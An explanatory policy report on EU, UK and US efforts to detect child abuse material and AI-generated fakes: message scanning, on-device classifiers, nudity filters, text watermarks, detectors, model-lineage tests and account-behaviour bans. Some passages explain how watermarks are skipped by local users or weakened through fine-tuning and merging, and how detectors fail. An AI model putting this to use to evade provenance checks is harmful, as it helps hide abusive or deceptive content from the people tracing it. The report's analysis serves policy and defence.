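EU privacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exemption to scan them voluntarily. A temporary law had provided one since 2021. On 26 March 2026, Parliament refused to extend it, and it expired on 3 April, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026). Two days before it expired, the IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that children would feel the consequences from the first day. Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) reports that some large companies kept scanning after the law expired.

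A replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, followed in July and lets companies scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028. It requires a person to confirm any newly discovered image, or any suspected grooming, before a company reports it (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC*, 2026). Companies must also publish the false positive rates of their scanners. The first reports are due six months after the law took effect and should give the public better evidence than it has had so far, although only for unencrypted messages.

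The regulation's exemption doesn't cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". "Will be" includes messages scanned on the sender's phone before the app encrypts them, and "has been" includes messages scanned on the recipient's phone after decryption. A company therefore can't use the exemption to scan encrypted chats on either phone.

*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as companies that scan under these rules. Their scanners can find known images in ordinary email and other unencrypted messages, but people can avoid the scanners by switching to an encrypted app.

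#### The permanent law

By late May 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed that the permanent law must not weaken or circumvent encryption and would not oblige any company to create access to encrypted messages. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council of the EU, explained in the Council's *Presidency compromise texts on detection* (2026) that this excluded encrypted content from the law and ruled out both voluntary searches and detection orders for it. Meister inferred that client-side scanning was no longer under consideration.

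In a second note, written in June, the Cypriot government describes the agreement differently. It says encrypted communications are within the law's scope but companies have no duty to decrypt them. On that reading, an encrypted service might still have other obligations, such as assessing the risk of abuse. More importantly, a ban on requiring companies to scan encrypted messages doesn't necessarily prevent them from scanning voluntarily.

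Voluntary scanning was also the main remaining dispute. At least nine governments wanted to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* summarises. Parliament wanted searches for known images only, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. The Council's own lawyers partly agreed with Parliament, because they considered general searches of private communications unlawful even when voluntary. A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, as Rudl reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

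Encryption came back into dispute on 1 December, when the French news site Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which had taken over from Cyprus as chair of the Council. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, and that companies could then scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them. Nearly 600 scientists called on the EU to abandon its plans for indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

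As of 5 December 2026, the member states and Parliament had not agreed on a permanent law. The member states' ambassadors had met on 2 December, and the next round of talks with Parliament was due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary law, which excludes encrypted messages, remains in force until April 2028.

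## Scanning AI generation on the device

The scanners in these disputes check what people send. A similar scanner could check pictures and text earlier, when a model on someone's own computer generates them. It might stop a fake nude before anyone shared it. But it would have to judge content that nobody has seen before, and the computer's owner may not want it there.

### Why hash lists miss new content

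Hash lists miss new pictures, and an image model makes a new one every time. If a teenager turns a classmate's holiday photo into a fake nude, no list contains the result.

Hash matching can still catch a known abuse image when someone feeds it into a model, but it would miss a harmless holiday photo used the same way, because no list of known abuse images would include it.

The device needs a classifier to judge new content. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples, and it scores each new picture by how closely it resembles forbidden content. Choosing the cut-off score involves the same trade-off as with perceptual hashes. Scheffler and Mayer distinguish between the content a system flags and the content it is meant to flag. A hash list mostly errs by missing forbidden content, whereas a classifier also flags permitted content by mistake.

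Some of these errors are hard to avoid because the content alone doesn't show whether it is harmful. A classifier can detect nudity but not whether the person agreed to the picture. It can estimate how old someone looks, but a generated person has no real age. A phishing email is meant to look like a bank's genuine email, and each of fifty fake comments about a candidate for mayor may be an ordinary sentence. Sexual images of children are easier to define, but possessing them is a crime in many countries, so few organisations can lawfully train a classifier on real examples.

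A classifier on the user's device is also hard to keep secret. Scheffler and Mayer use "server privacy" to mean that users learn nothing about a provider's secrets except the verdicts on content they submit. Even those verdicts can help someone avoid detection, especially if they have a model that can quickly produce another version of a rejected picture.

### Four places for a check

| Place | Who controls it | What it can see | Can the user replace it? |
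|---|---|---|---|
| The app that runs the model | The app's developer | The prompt, the output and often earlier drafts | Easily on a PC; on a phone, within the limits the system sets |
| The operating system | Apple, Google, Microsoft or a volunteer project | Whatever apps pass to it, or more if the vendor redesigns it | Rarely on an iPhone, on some Android phones, and on most PCs |
| The graphics driver or chip | The chip's maker | Calculations, but not readily what they depict | Often for a driver; a chip only by buying other hardware |
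| The screen or camera | The device's maker or the operating system's vendor | Everything the device displays or photographs | Rarely on a locked-down phone, but the check covers only that device |

The app has the most information because it receives both the prompt and the finished picture. It could detect that someone had uploaded a photo of a woman and asked the model to undress her. But people who run open-weight models choose their own app, and Casper and colleagues consider filters outside the model trivial to disable.

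An operating system can check a picture when an app asks it to or when the user opens the system's sharing menu. It doesn't normally inspect what a model produces inside an app's own memory. To cover every app, the vendor would have to make the system examine every file that apps save or every picture they draw, including work unrelated to AI. Someone who objected could install Linux on most PCs, but iPhone users have no practical alternative to Apple's system.

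Local models do most of their calculations on the graphics chip, which receives its work through a program called a driver. A few companies make nearly all the powerful chips, so a check built into their drivers could cover most of them. But abuse images would be hard to detect there, because the chip multiplies long lists of numbers in much the same way when it generates a landscape.

A driver can sometimes recognise the type of calculation a chip is running. In 2021, Nvidia tried to make its RTX 3060 graphics card less attractive to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card halved its mining speed when it detected the mining calculation. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit. That system only had to recognise one well-known calculation, which is much easier than judging a picture. Chip makers could also build hardware that runs only approved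 models, but people could still use the chips they already own.

Scanning the screen would capture a finished picture, whichever program had made it. It would also capture films, medical photographs, bank statements and every decrypted message. It would miss cloned voices and any picture that a program saved without displaying.

A camera check would be narrower, but it would miss generated pictures because they never pass through the lens. For example, it would allow a classmate's holiday photo and never scan a fake nude made from it.

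### What phones already check

Apple, like Google with Gemini Nano, checks the text that goes into and comes out of the model built into its phones. WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of an Apple session for app developers, describes Apple's built-in guardrails, to which developers add their own instructions to the model and limits on what users can enter. Apple's developer agreement now also requires "reasonable guardrails" in apps that use the model, according to AI Productivity's *Apple's Updated Developer Agreement Sets New Rules for On-Device AI*. Apple has not specified in detail what counts as reasonable, but it can use the rule as grounds to remove an app.

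These guardrails sometimes block harmless text. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complained that the model rejected mainstream political news and any article about someone's death. An Apple employee replied that the team was investigating. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, another developer reported that a test version of iOS 27 blocked a question about the snooker player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. These complaints don't show how often errors occur, because people rarely post about requests that work. Apple lets developers relax the guardrails for some tasks.

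Apple and Google also offer filters that check pictures for nudity, whether they came from a camera or an AI model. Apple's Communication Safety is on by default for users under 18. When a child receives a nude image or is about to send one, the phone blurs it, displays a warning and offers help. Since iOS 18, children under 13 have needed a parent's passcode to view the image if the parent has set one. Apple doesn't receive the picture or learn that the phone detected anything. The check covers Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime, shared albums and pictures that a child chooses to share in some other apps. Apple doesn't list pictures that stay in the child's photo library, so a fake that a child makes but doesn't share would probably go unchecked.

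Apple originally planned to let parents of children under 13 be notified when their child sent or received such an image, according to TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024). That would have helped some parents protect their children, but it could have endangered a child who had an abusive parent or was not ready to come out as gay. Apple later said that the feature sent no notifications to the parent or anyone else. The passcode is a compromise, because a parent finds out only if a young child wants to view the image.

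In iOS 27, Apple added detection of gore and violence, as well as a way for children to report whoever sent them a nude image in iMessage or a FaceTime video call. A report sends the image to Apple, which may act against the sender's account or inform the police. Apple learns about the image only if the child reports it.

Android's Sensitive Content Warnings are similar but cover only Google Messages. Parents control the feature for children whose accounts they supervise. It is on by default for other teenagers, who can turn it off, and adults can turn it on. Google acknowledges that the filter sometimes flags harmless images and misses nude ones.

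The classifier belongs to a system component called SafetyCore. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it classifies content only when an app requests it and doesn't send the content or the result to Google. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the makers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, said SafetyCore does not provide client-side scanning. They seem to have meant scanning that reports what it finds, since SafetyCore does check content on the device but keeps the result there.

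Apple lets developers use its nudity classifier in their apps, so the maker of an image generator could presumably run it on each new picture. But using it is optional, and developers who design apps to digitally undress people have little reason to do so.

### Britain's plan to block nudity

The British government wants phones to do more than warn children. On 8 June 2026, then prime minister Keir Starmer gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from sending nude images and threatened to change the law if they did not, as South China Morning Post's *UK's Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months* (2026) reported. Members of Parliament also called for urgent action, according to NSPCC's *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026).

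Both companies made commitments. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, Nandy (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament on 8 September that the companies had made progress on blocking nude images instead of blurring them, but that their proposals did not match the scale of the problem. She promised a law requiring protections on devices and said the government would also require the apps that children use to prevent access to nudity.

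The next day, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) set out the principles for the law. It must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image, including with the camera or in other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default, and only adults who have verified their age will be able to lift it. The department gave no date for the bill and said it would reconsider whether a bill was needed if companies acted first. In late 2026, the government had committed to legislate, but the plan was not yet law.

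Most of the problem the government described involves real photographs. It cited an Internet Watch Foundation finding that 91% of child sexual abuse reports in 2024 included images the children had made of themselves. A nudity filter on a child's phone would also help with AI fakes, because it detects nudity however the picture was made.

No existing classifier can make nude images "impossible" to view. A stricter cut-off would let fewer through but block more swimming photos, paintings and medical pictures. The filter might also have to check everything on the screen, because checking only shared pictures would miss many that a child views or creates.

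*UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that child-safety groups supported the plan, while privacy experts warned about scanning. The published principles don't require phones to report nude images to anyone, so the plan differs greatly from Apple's abandoned 2021 scheme. But adults would have to prove their age before viewing lawful images on their own phones. Depending on the method, a company might then hold a copy of their identity document or an age estimate based on their face.

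The June challenge concerned phones and tablets. The September press release refers more broadly to companies' devices but does not specify whether the law would cover gaming PCs. This matters for local generation because many people run image models on PCs, which are much easier to modify than phones and tablets.

### Banknotes and gun parts

Manufacturers have long added checks to other tools that people use in private. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes. In early 2004, users found that Adobe's image editor, Photoshop, would not open some pictures of banknotes. Adobe confirmed that it had added a detector supplied by a group of central banks. The detector protected users' privacy because it blocked the picture without reporting them.

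This worked without an industry-wide law, partly because banknotes are unusually easy to recognise. Central banks design the notes and can include patterns that machines detect. There are few designs, and hardly anyone needs a perfect copy of one. It also helped that a handful of large companies made most of the colour copiers. Even so, people could use image editors that lacked the check. The check's effect on counterfeiting is hard to isolate because banks also introduced holograms and other protections.

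In 2026, lawmakers in several US states, including New York, Washington and California, considered bills to require similar checks in 3D printers. A printer would have to detect blueprints for gun parts and block them from being printed. Checking designs against a list of known blueprints could catch people who downloaded a popular design and printed it unchanged. But people can redesign parts, and many gun parts resemble ordinary tubes, springs and brackets. The printer would have to determine what a shape was for, often without access to the designs for the other parts.

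A 3D printer that stored its own list of banned designs could block a design without reporting it to anyone. If it sent each design to a server for checking, the server's operator would see what people were making at home, including inventions they had not yet patented. Many hobby printers also run open-source software that their owners can replace.

For scanning, AI-made images are more like gun parts than banknotes, because no central authority designs harmful pictures to be recognisable and many harmless pictures look like harmful ones. Open-weight models also spread more easily than printers, because people can copy them without buying anything.

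### A hundred million images a day

Suppose people generate 100 million images a day on devices with a scanner, and 1,000 of the images are criminal. The classifier catches 90% of the criminal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces

1,000 × 0.9 = 900 true alarms and

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 112 is true, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of harmless images correctly. Harmless images are so much more common than criminal ones that this small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

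Now suppose that nine in ten offenders switch to software without the scanner, and that each offender makes the same number of images:

| | Every offender uses scanned software | Nine in ten use other software |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal images the scanner sees | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| True alarms as a share of all alarms | 1 in 112 | 1 in 1,112 |
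| Share of all criminal images found | 90% | 9% |

Ordinary users have no reason to switch, so the scanner raises as many false alarms against innocent people as before, while its benefit shrinks by nine-tenths.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic, since the classifiers in Scheffler and Mayer's survey did no better than 1%. At 1%, the scanner would produce about a million false alarms a day, and one alarm in 1,112 would be true even if no offender switched. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, or about nine in ten million once most offenders had switched.

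A company could hire people to check the alarms. If each image took 30 seconds, 100,000 daily false alarms would take 833 hours to check, or a day's work for about 104 people. A large company could easily afford this. The bigger problem is that strangers would look at about 36.5 million harmless private pictures a year.

Apple planned to wait for several alarms before acting on iCloud photos. This approach works badly for near-identical pictures, and many people generate dozens of versions of one image. Suppose an artist makes 200 versions of a painting of a nude adult in an afternoon, and the classifier misjudges that style one time in ten. She would set off about 20 false alarms, compared with an expected 0.2 at the average rate of 0.1%.

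A nudity filter on a child's phone has an easier task because it doesn't have to distinguish criminal pictures from legal ones, and because nude pictures are far more common than criminal ones. If one million of the 100 million images were nude, the same error rates would give 900,000 true alarms and 99,000 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be correct.

### Drafts that nobody was meant to see

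A message scanner examines what a person has decided to send, but a scanner built into a local model would also examine drafts that its user meant to delete. These could include a novelist's murder scene, a survivor's account of abuse, or a question someone is too embarrassed to ask a doctor. Sokhansanj gives political activists as another example, since local models let them prepare material where neither companies nor governments can watch.

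Drafting most kinds of content is not a crime. Someone who writes fifty fake comments about a candidate for mayor may decide not to post any of them. If a scanner reported the comments, this person would be accused of something they had not done. The main exception is synthetic sexual images of children, which are often illegal to possess. These images are the strongest argument for checking private output, but the people who make them also have more reason than anyone else to find software that doesn't check.

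The cost to privacy depends heavily on what happens after an alarm:

| Response | Who learns of the alarm | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Only the user | Interrupts someone who can then continue |
| Blocking | Only the user | Stops harmless work |
| Reporting | The company, its reviewers and perhaps the police | Shows strangers a private picture and may put its maker under suspicion |

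In the example above, 100,000 false warnings a day would be a minor nuisance, since users would see about one for every thousand harmless images. The same classifier would be unacceptable if it sent every alarm straight to the police.

Blocking keeps the picture private, but it lets a company decide what adults can make for themselves. It also makes mistakes awkward to correct, because someone who wants a wrongful block fixed may have to send the company the picture or prompt they wanted to keep private.

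Even a warning is private only if the device doesn't keep a record of it. The police could read stored warnings on a seized phone, and so could a controlling partner who knew the passcode. Scheffler and Mayer are also concerned that a small change in code could turn a filter into a reporting system. That risk is more serious here because the filter would already have access to everything the user made.

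### Children, casual users and locked-down phones

The case for checking generated images is strongest on a child's phone. Parents already control many of its settings, and the child usually can't replace the operating system. If a 14-year-old used an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, the phone could block the picture before anyone shared it, without having to notify anyone outside the family. It would block any nude image, so it wouldn't have to determine the classmate's age or whether she had agreed.

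A check might also influence adults who act on impulse. A warning may be enough to stop someone who is curious about a "nudify" feature but hasn't thought about the person in the photo. Warnings deterred some of the men in Prichard's experiments, although those men were visiting a website, not using a model in private. The check should be on by default, since the people it is meant to reach would rarely turn it on. Apple offers adults a Sensitive Content Warning, but it is designed to protect them from unwanted pictures, not to discourage them from making any.

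Phones suit such checks better than PCs because Apple and Google control the operating system and the main app stores. But this control has not kept harmful apps out. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a Wired investigation that found more than 400 apps people could use to make deepfakes. Sherman works for UltraViolet, a group that campaigns against the apps. The count doesn't measure how often people abuse them. Three US senators questioned technology companies about nudify apps in November, according to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026).

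Apple and Google can test AI image apps and remove the ones that undress people, without inspecting anyone's pictures. They should do this before they scan what adults make. Removing an app from the store would also work against apps that send photos to a hosted model, which a check on local generation would not detect. A nudity filter on children's phones would still be useful for apps that the companies missed, but neither measure would stop a teenager from using an image model on the family PC.

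## Identifying AI output and models once they leave the device

Fake nudes, phishing emails, and fabricated speeches made on a private device usually have to pass through someone else's service to reach an audience. Software that the maker doesn't control can then examine them for the first time. Hash lists miss new content, so platforms and recipients need other signals to identify it.

| Signal | What the checker needs | What a positive result suggests | Main weakness |
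|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark added during generation | The content and a key or detection tool | A particular company's system made it | People who run a model themselves can leave it out |
| Watermark trained into the weights | The text and a key | A particular model, or a close descendant, wrote it | Further training weakens it |
| Detector that needs no watermark | The content alone | The content resembles AI output | Errors rise with unfamiliar models and edited files |
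| Heritage test | Usually the weights of two models | One model descends from the other | It doesn't trace a picture or text to its maker |
| Account behaviour | Metadata | The account acts like a bulk sender | Small or patient operations look normal |

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and software then picks one, favouring high scores. The best-known text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, slightly alters this choice:

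1. A secret key and the previous token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before it picks one.
3. Someone who has the key can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) puts a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list and uses a bonus of 2.3, which multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*^2.3, or about ten. If every token were equally suitable, about 77% of the text would be green. The real share is lower because often only one word fits, whether or not it is green.

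Let *T* be the number of tokens in a text, *g* the number that are green and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The test measures how far *g* lies above the number expected by chance:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*).

We would expect an unmarked text of 200 tokens to have 50 green tokens when γ = 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 6.12. A text with 80 green tokens has a *z* of 30 / 6.12 = 4.9. Only about one unmarked text in 450,000 would have at least that many by chance.

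Short texts are much harder to judge. A 25-token comment with the same proportion of green tokens has ten, compared with an expected 6.25. Its *z* is only 1.7, and about one unmarked comment in 14 would score at least that high. If investigators suspected that fifty such comments accusing a candidate for mayor came from the same source, they could test all 1,250 tokens together and get a *z* of about 12, provided the comments were not near copies of each other. They would first need a reason to group the comments, such as suspicious behaviour by the accounts that posted them.

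Editing weakens the signal because replacing a word may turn a green word into a red one, and it also changes the green and red lists for the next word. Image and audio watermarks instead hide a faint pattern in the pixels or sound, which the matching detector can find.

### Why people who run their own models can skip it

The provider's software adds the bonus for green tokens after the model has calculated its scores. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who run an open-weight model control this step and can pick tokens from the original scores instead.

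The makers of local software could still turn on watermarking by default. Like a default filter, it would mostly affect casual users, including some who share a deepfake on impulse.

A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that content is genuine. If nearly all output from hosted models carries a watermark and people learn to look for it, an unmarked fake from a private computer could seem more believable than it does now.

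### Watermarks trained into the weights

A developer can instead train the model to favour green tokens, so that its output carries the watermark even when it runs on ordinary software. In the most common method, one copy of the model generates text with the watermark and a second copy learns to imitate its choices. Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the model's weights. Its detector uses the model to check whether a text reflects those numbers.

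Most people who download a model use a changed version of it, so the mark also has to survive changes that have nothing to do with hiding. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. After each change, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens and recorded how many the detector recognised at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Change to the model | Imitation method | GaussMark |
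|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal blend with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of full training on maths | 75% | 69% |
| 2,500 steps of full training on maths | 55% | 66% |
| 500 steps of full training on general web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full training on general web text | 22% | 29% |

The result for compression is encouraging because most large models need to be compressed to fit on a laptop. Someone who downloads a compressed copy of the official model and changes nothing else would still produce marked text. The results for further training are much worse, and they matter more for misuse because people who want an unrestricted model often download one that somebody has retrained. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test training that removes refusals. How much of the watermark survives such training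 probably depends on how closely the new training text resembles what people later generate.

Longer training on marked text helps the mark survive later training. In an experiment with the much smaller GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues increased the training on marked text from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of later training on maths, the detector still recognised 91% of texts, compared with 66% when the training on marked text was shorter. The gain was smaller after later training on general web text, from 73% to 84%. Repeating this with a large modern model would be expensive.

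Merging, or blending models together, is also common. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to Scharff and colleagues, who designed a watermark to survive merging. At each training step, they temporarily blended the marked model with the unmarked original and adjusted the marked model so that the blend would also favour green tokens. With one popular merging technique, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51.

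Fine-tuning the model still made its text harder to detect. Before fine-tuning, the detector recognised about 98% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%. After the model was fine-tuned on a subject such as maths or German, the detector recognised about 15–25% of texts on that subject and 28–40% of texts on other subjects.

Even a durable watermark would identify only the model. Everyone who downloads the same file gets the same mark, so an investigator who found it in a scam email would learn which model the scammer probably used but almost nothing about who the scammer was. If developers adopted such marks, they could still help researchers estimate how much misuse involves local models, which is now mostly guesswork.

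### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors are classifiers that look for traces of the generation process. Image generators leave faint regularities in texture and noise. In fake videos, the lips may not quite match the sound. AI-written text tends to have more predictable wording than human writing.

Developers usually report excellent results for their detectors on their own test sets, but files that circulate online are harder to classify. People have compressed, cropped and captioned them, and they may come from a generator that wasn't represented in the detector's training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on images, audio and video that people had shared or submitted for checking during 2024. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine file. The AUC of leading open-source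 detectors was 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older tests. With a drop of that size, a detector that had scored 0.95 on the older tests would do roughly as well as random guessing. The best commercial tools judged around four in five images and videos correctly, which was better than the open-source detectors but less accurate than human forensic analysts.

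Text detectors vary even more. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-written. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas reported much better results for newer commercial products. The best of them, Pangram, made almost no mistakes, even when software had reworded the text to disguise it, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. The old claim that nobody can detect AI text is out of date. But the AI text in this test came from hosted models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the results don't show how well Pangram would recognise text from a retrained local model.

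Both tests are at least a year old, and generators and detectors have changed since.

Even a detector that made no errors would only show whether a model made something, not whether it is harmful. A bank may use AI to write its genuine emails, and a criminal may write a phishing message without it. Detection is most useful for content whose harm depends on people believing it is real, such as a fake recording of a politician accepting a bribe. It is least useful for sexual images of a real person made without consent, which are harmful even when everyone knows they are fake.

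### Testing whether one model descends from another

When a model that makes abuse images appears online under a new name, its developer may have built it from a popular image model, and investigators may want to know which one.

The usual way to test whether one model was derived from another is to compare their weights. Models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, whereas a fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to the original's. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. A developer can also plant a distinctive behaviour in its model, such as an unusual answer to a secret question. If it suspects an online service of running the model, it could then ask the service that question, without needing access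 to the service's weights.

Comparing two models takes little computation, but comparing every model with every other soon becomes impractical. The 11,598 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found would form about 67 million pairs. A host with a narrower question could compare each upload with a few dozen well-known base models, which would take far less work. If a developer withdrew a model because of a dangerous flaw, the host could use this test to find renamed descendants of that model.

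Casper and colleagues identify several gaps in methods for tracing a model's origin. Most methods assume a single parent, so they struggle with merged models. They also miss distilled models, because these share none of the original's weights. People who disguise a model's origin are even harder to catch. A host also needs to know any method's error rates before relying on it to delete anything.

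These tests work on models that someone has published or offers as a service, or that are on a seized computer. They could help enforce a licence or identify the source of an abusive model, but they can't reveal what people generate in private.

### How WhatsApp bans accounts without reading messages

Watermarks and detectors examine content, which the operator of an encrypted service can't see. WhatsApp instead looks for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users. It described its approach in a 2019 white paper on bulk messaging, which divides detection into three stages:

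1. **Registration.** WhatsApp checks whether the phone number resembles numbers that it recently banned, and whether the computer network has a history of abuse. About 20% of bans happened at this stage.
2. **Messaging.** An account that registered five minutes ago and tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds is almost certainly automated. So, probably, is one that quickly creates dozens of groups, or that sends messages without ever triggering the "typing" indicator.
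3. **Feedback.** Reports and blocks by other users count against an account, although WhatsApp also checks for organised campaigns to get someone banned.

In 2019, WhatsApp was banning about 2 million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour, more than 75% of them without a recent user report. In January 2025, it banned about 9.9 million accounts in India alone, including 1.3 million before any user had complained. In August 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year.

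These figures are for accounts, not people, and one scam centre may register thousands. Meta said it had caught many of the 6.8 million before the scammers could use them, so the total is a poor measure of how much fraud the bans prevented.

An account's behaviour is useful for detecting AI-written spam because it doesn't depend on the wording of the messages. A fraudster with a local model can defeat any filter that looks for copies by writing a different message to each of 10,000 strangers, but the account still has to contact all of them.

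In 2025, WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI disrupted a scam operation run from a centre in Cambodia. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write a first text message that led people to a WhatsApp chat, and then moved them to Telegram. If the scammers had used a local model, OpenAI would have had nothing to contribute, but WhatsApp would still have seen the same accounts and sending patterns.

The method catches much less when the fraud is slow or narrowly aimed. Someone who spends weeks winning the trust of one lonely person may look like any other user. A stolen account is also hard to detect because it has years of normal history. AI may make large operations harder to spot too, since a model that can keep up thousands of plausible conversations will get more replies and fewer blocks than old-fashioned spam. When ordinary people forward a deepfake to their families, no single account behaves unusually.

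WhatsApp learns nothing about what messages contain, but it has to collect and analyse a lot of metadata about all its users. Mistakes can also harm legitimate users. A community organiser who messages hundreds of new volunteers behaves somewhat like a spammer, and a ban could cut the organiser off from all of them at once.

### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect the mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and bans "nudifier" apps from December, according to Ropes & Gray's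 *You Talkin to Me?* (2026).

The treatment of local generation depends on a distinction between a *model* and a *system*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it as follows:

| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| The maker of an image-generating app, even a free and open-source one | Mark the output and provide detection |
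| A developer that publishes only a model's weights | None, though the Commission encourages marking at the level of the model |
| A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media | No duty to label it, unless the activity is professional |

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But if this reading is right, the rules leave out much of the misuse that happens on private devices. A company that sells a desktop image generator must mark its pictures, but the developer of the open-weight model inside it doesn't have to. Someone who downloads the weights, runs them with software that doesn't mark its output and posts a fake of a neighbour has no labelling duty under the Act, though other laws, such as those on defamation or intimate images, may still apply.

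These limits are understandable because developers can't yet make a watermark that reliably survives retraining, and the law requires only what is technically feasible. Policing what individuals make for themselves would also be much more intrusive than marking a company's product.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, explains how companies can comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code calls for most providers to use both an invisible watermark and, where the file format allows it, digitally signed metadata. Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark but is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot. Text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. This makes sense statistically, because watermarks are harder to detect in short text, but it exempts nearly every fake comment and scam text.

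Under the code, providers should also offer detection tools that are generally free and don't retain what people submit. By 2 February 2027, they must offer a way for watermark detection to work across companies. Otherwise, somebody with a suspicious picture might have to try a separate tool for every provider. Some companies already share a watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the partners in Google's efforts, including its SynthID watermark, to promote trust across platforms.

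By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories to the part on marking include Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which all publish open-weight models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai, whose models are among the most popular for local use, are not on the list. They may comply in other ways, but Article 50 imposes no obligations on them where they publish only weights.

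According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft went further by suggesting that developers of open-weight models train marks into the weights, so that companies building on those models could comply more easily.

### California's rules for hosts and platforms

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that these providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The Act doesn't require them to mark text.

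Further duties follow in stages under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025):

- **From 1 January 2027**, websites that offer model weights or source code for download must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that fails to place the required disclosures.
- **From the same date**, large online platforms must look for provenance data, meaning embedded information about where content came from. They must show users what they find and must not knowingly remove it if they can avoid doing so.
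- **From 1 January 2028**, new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state must offer to mark what they record, and must do so by default, where this is technically feasible.

The duty on hosts reaches open-weight models in a way the EU's rules do not, because it applies to sites such as Hugging Face. Its effect is hard to predict. A set of weights places no disclosure in any output until somebody runs it, and even then the disclosure may depend on the software they use. The duty also applies only when a host acts "knowingly", which gives hosts little reason to test uploads. If the state enforces the rule strictly, hosts may remove many harmless models along with the harmful ones.

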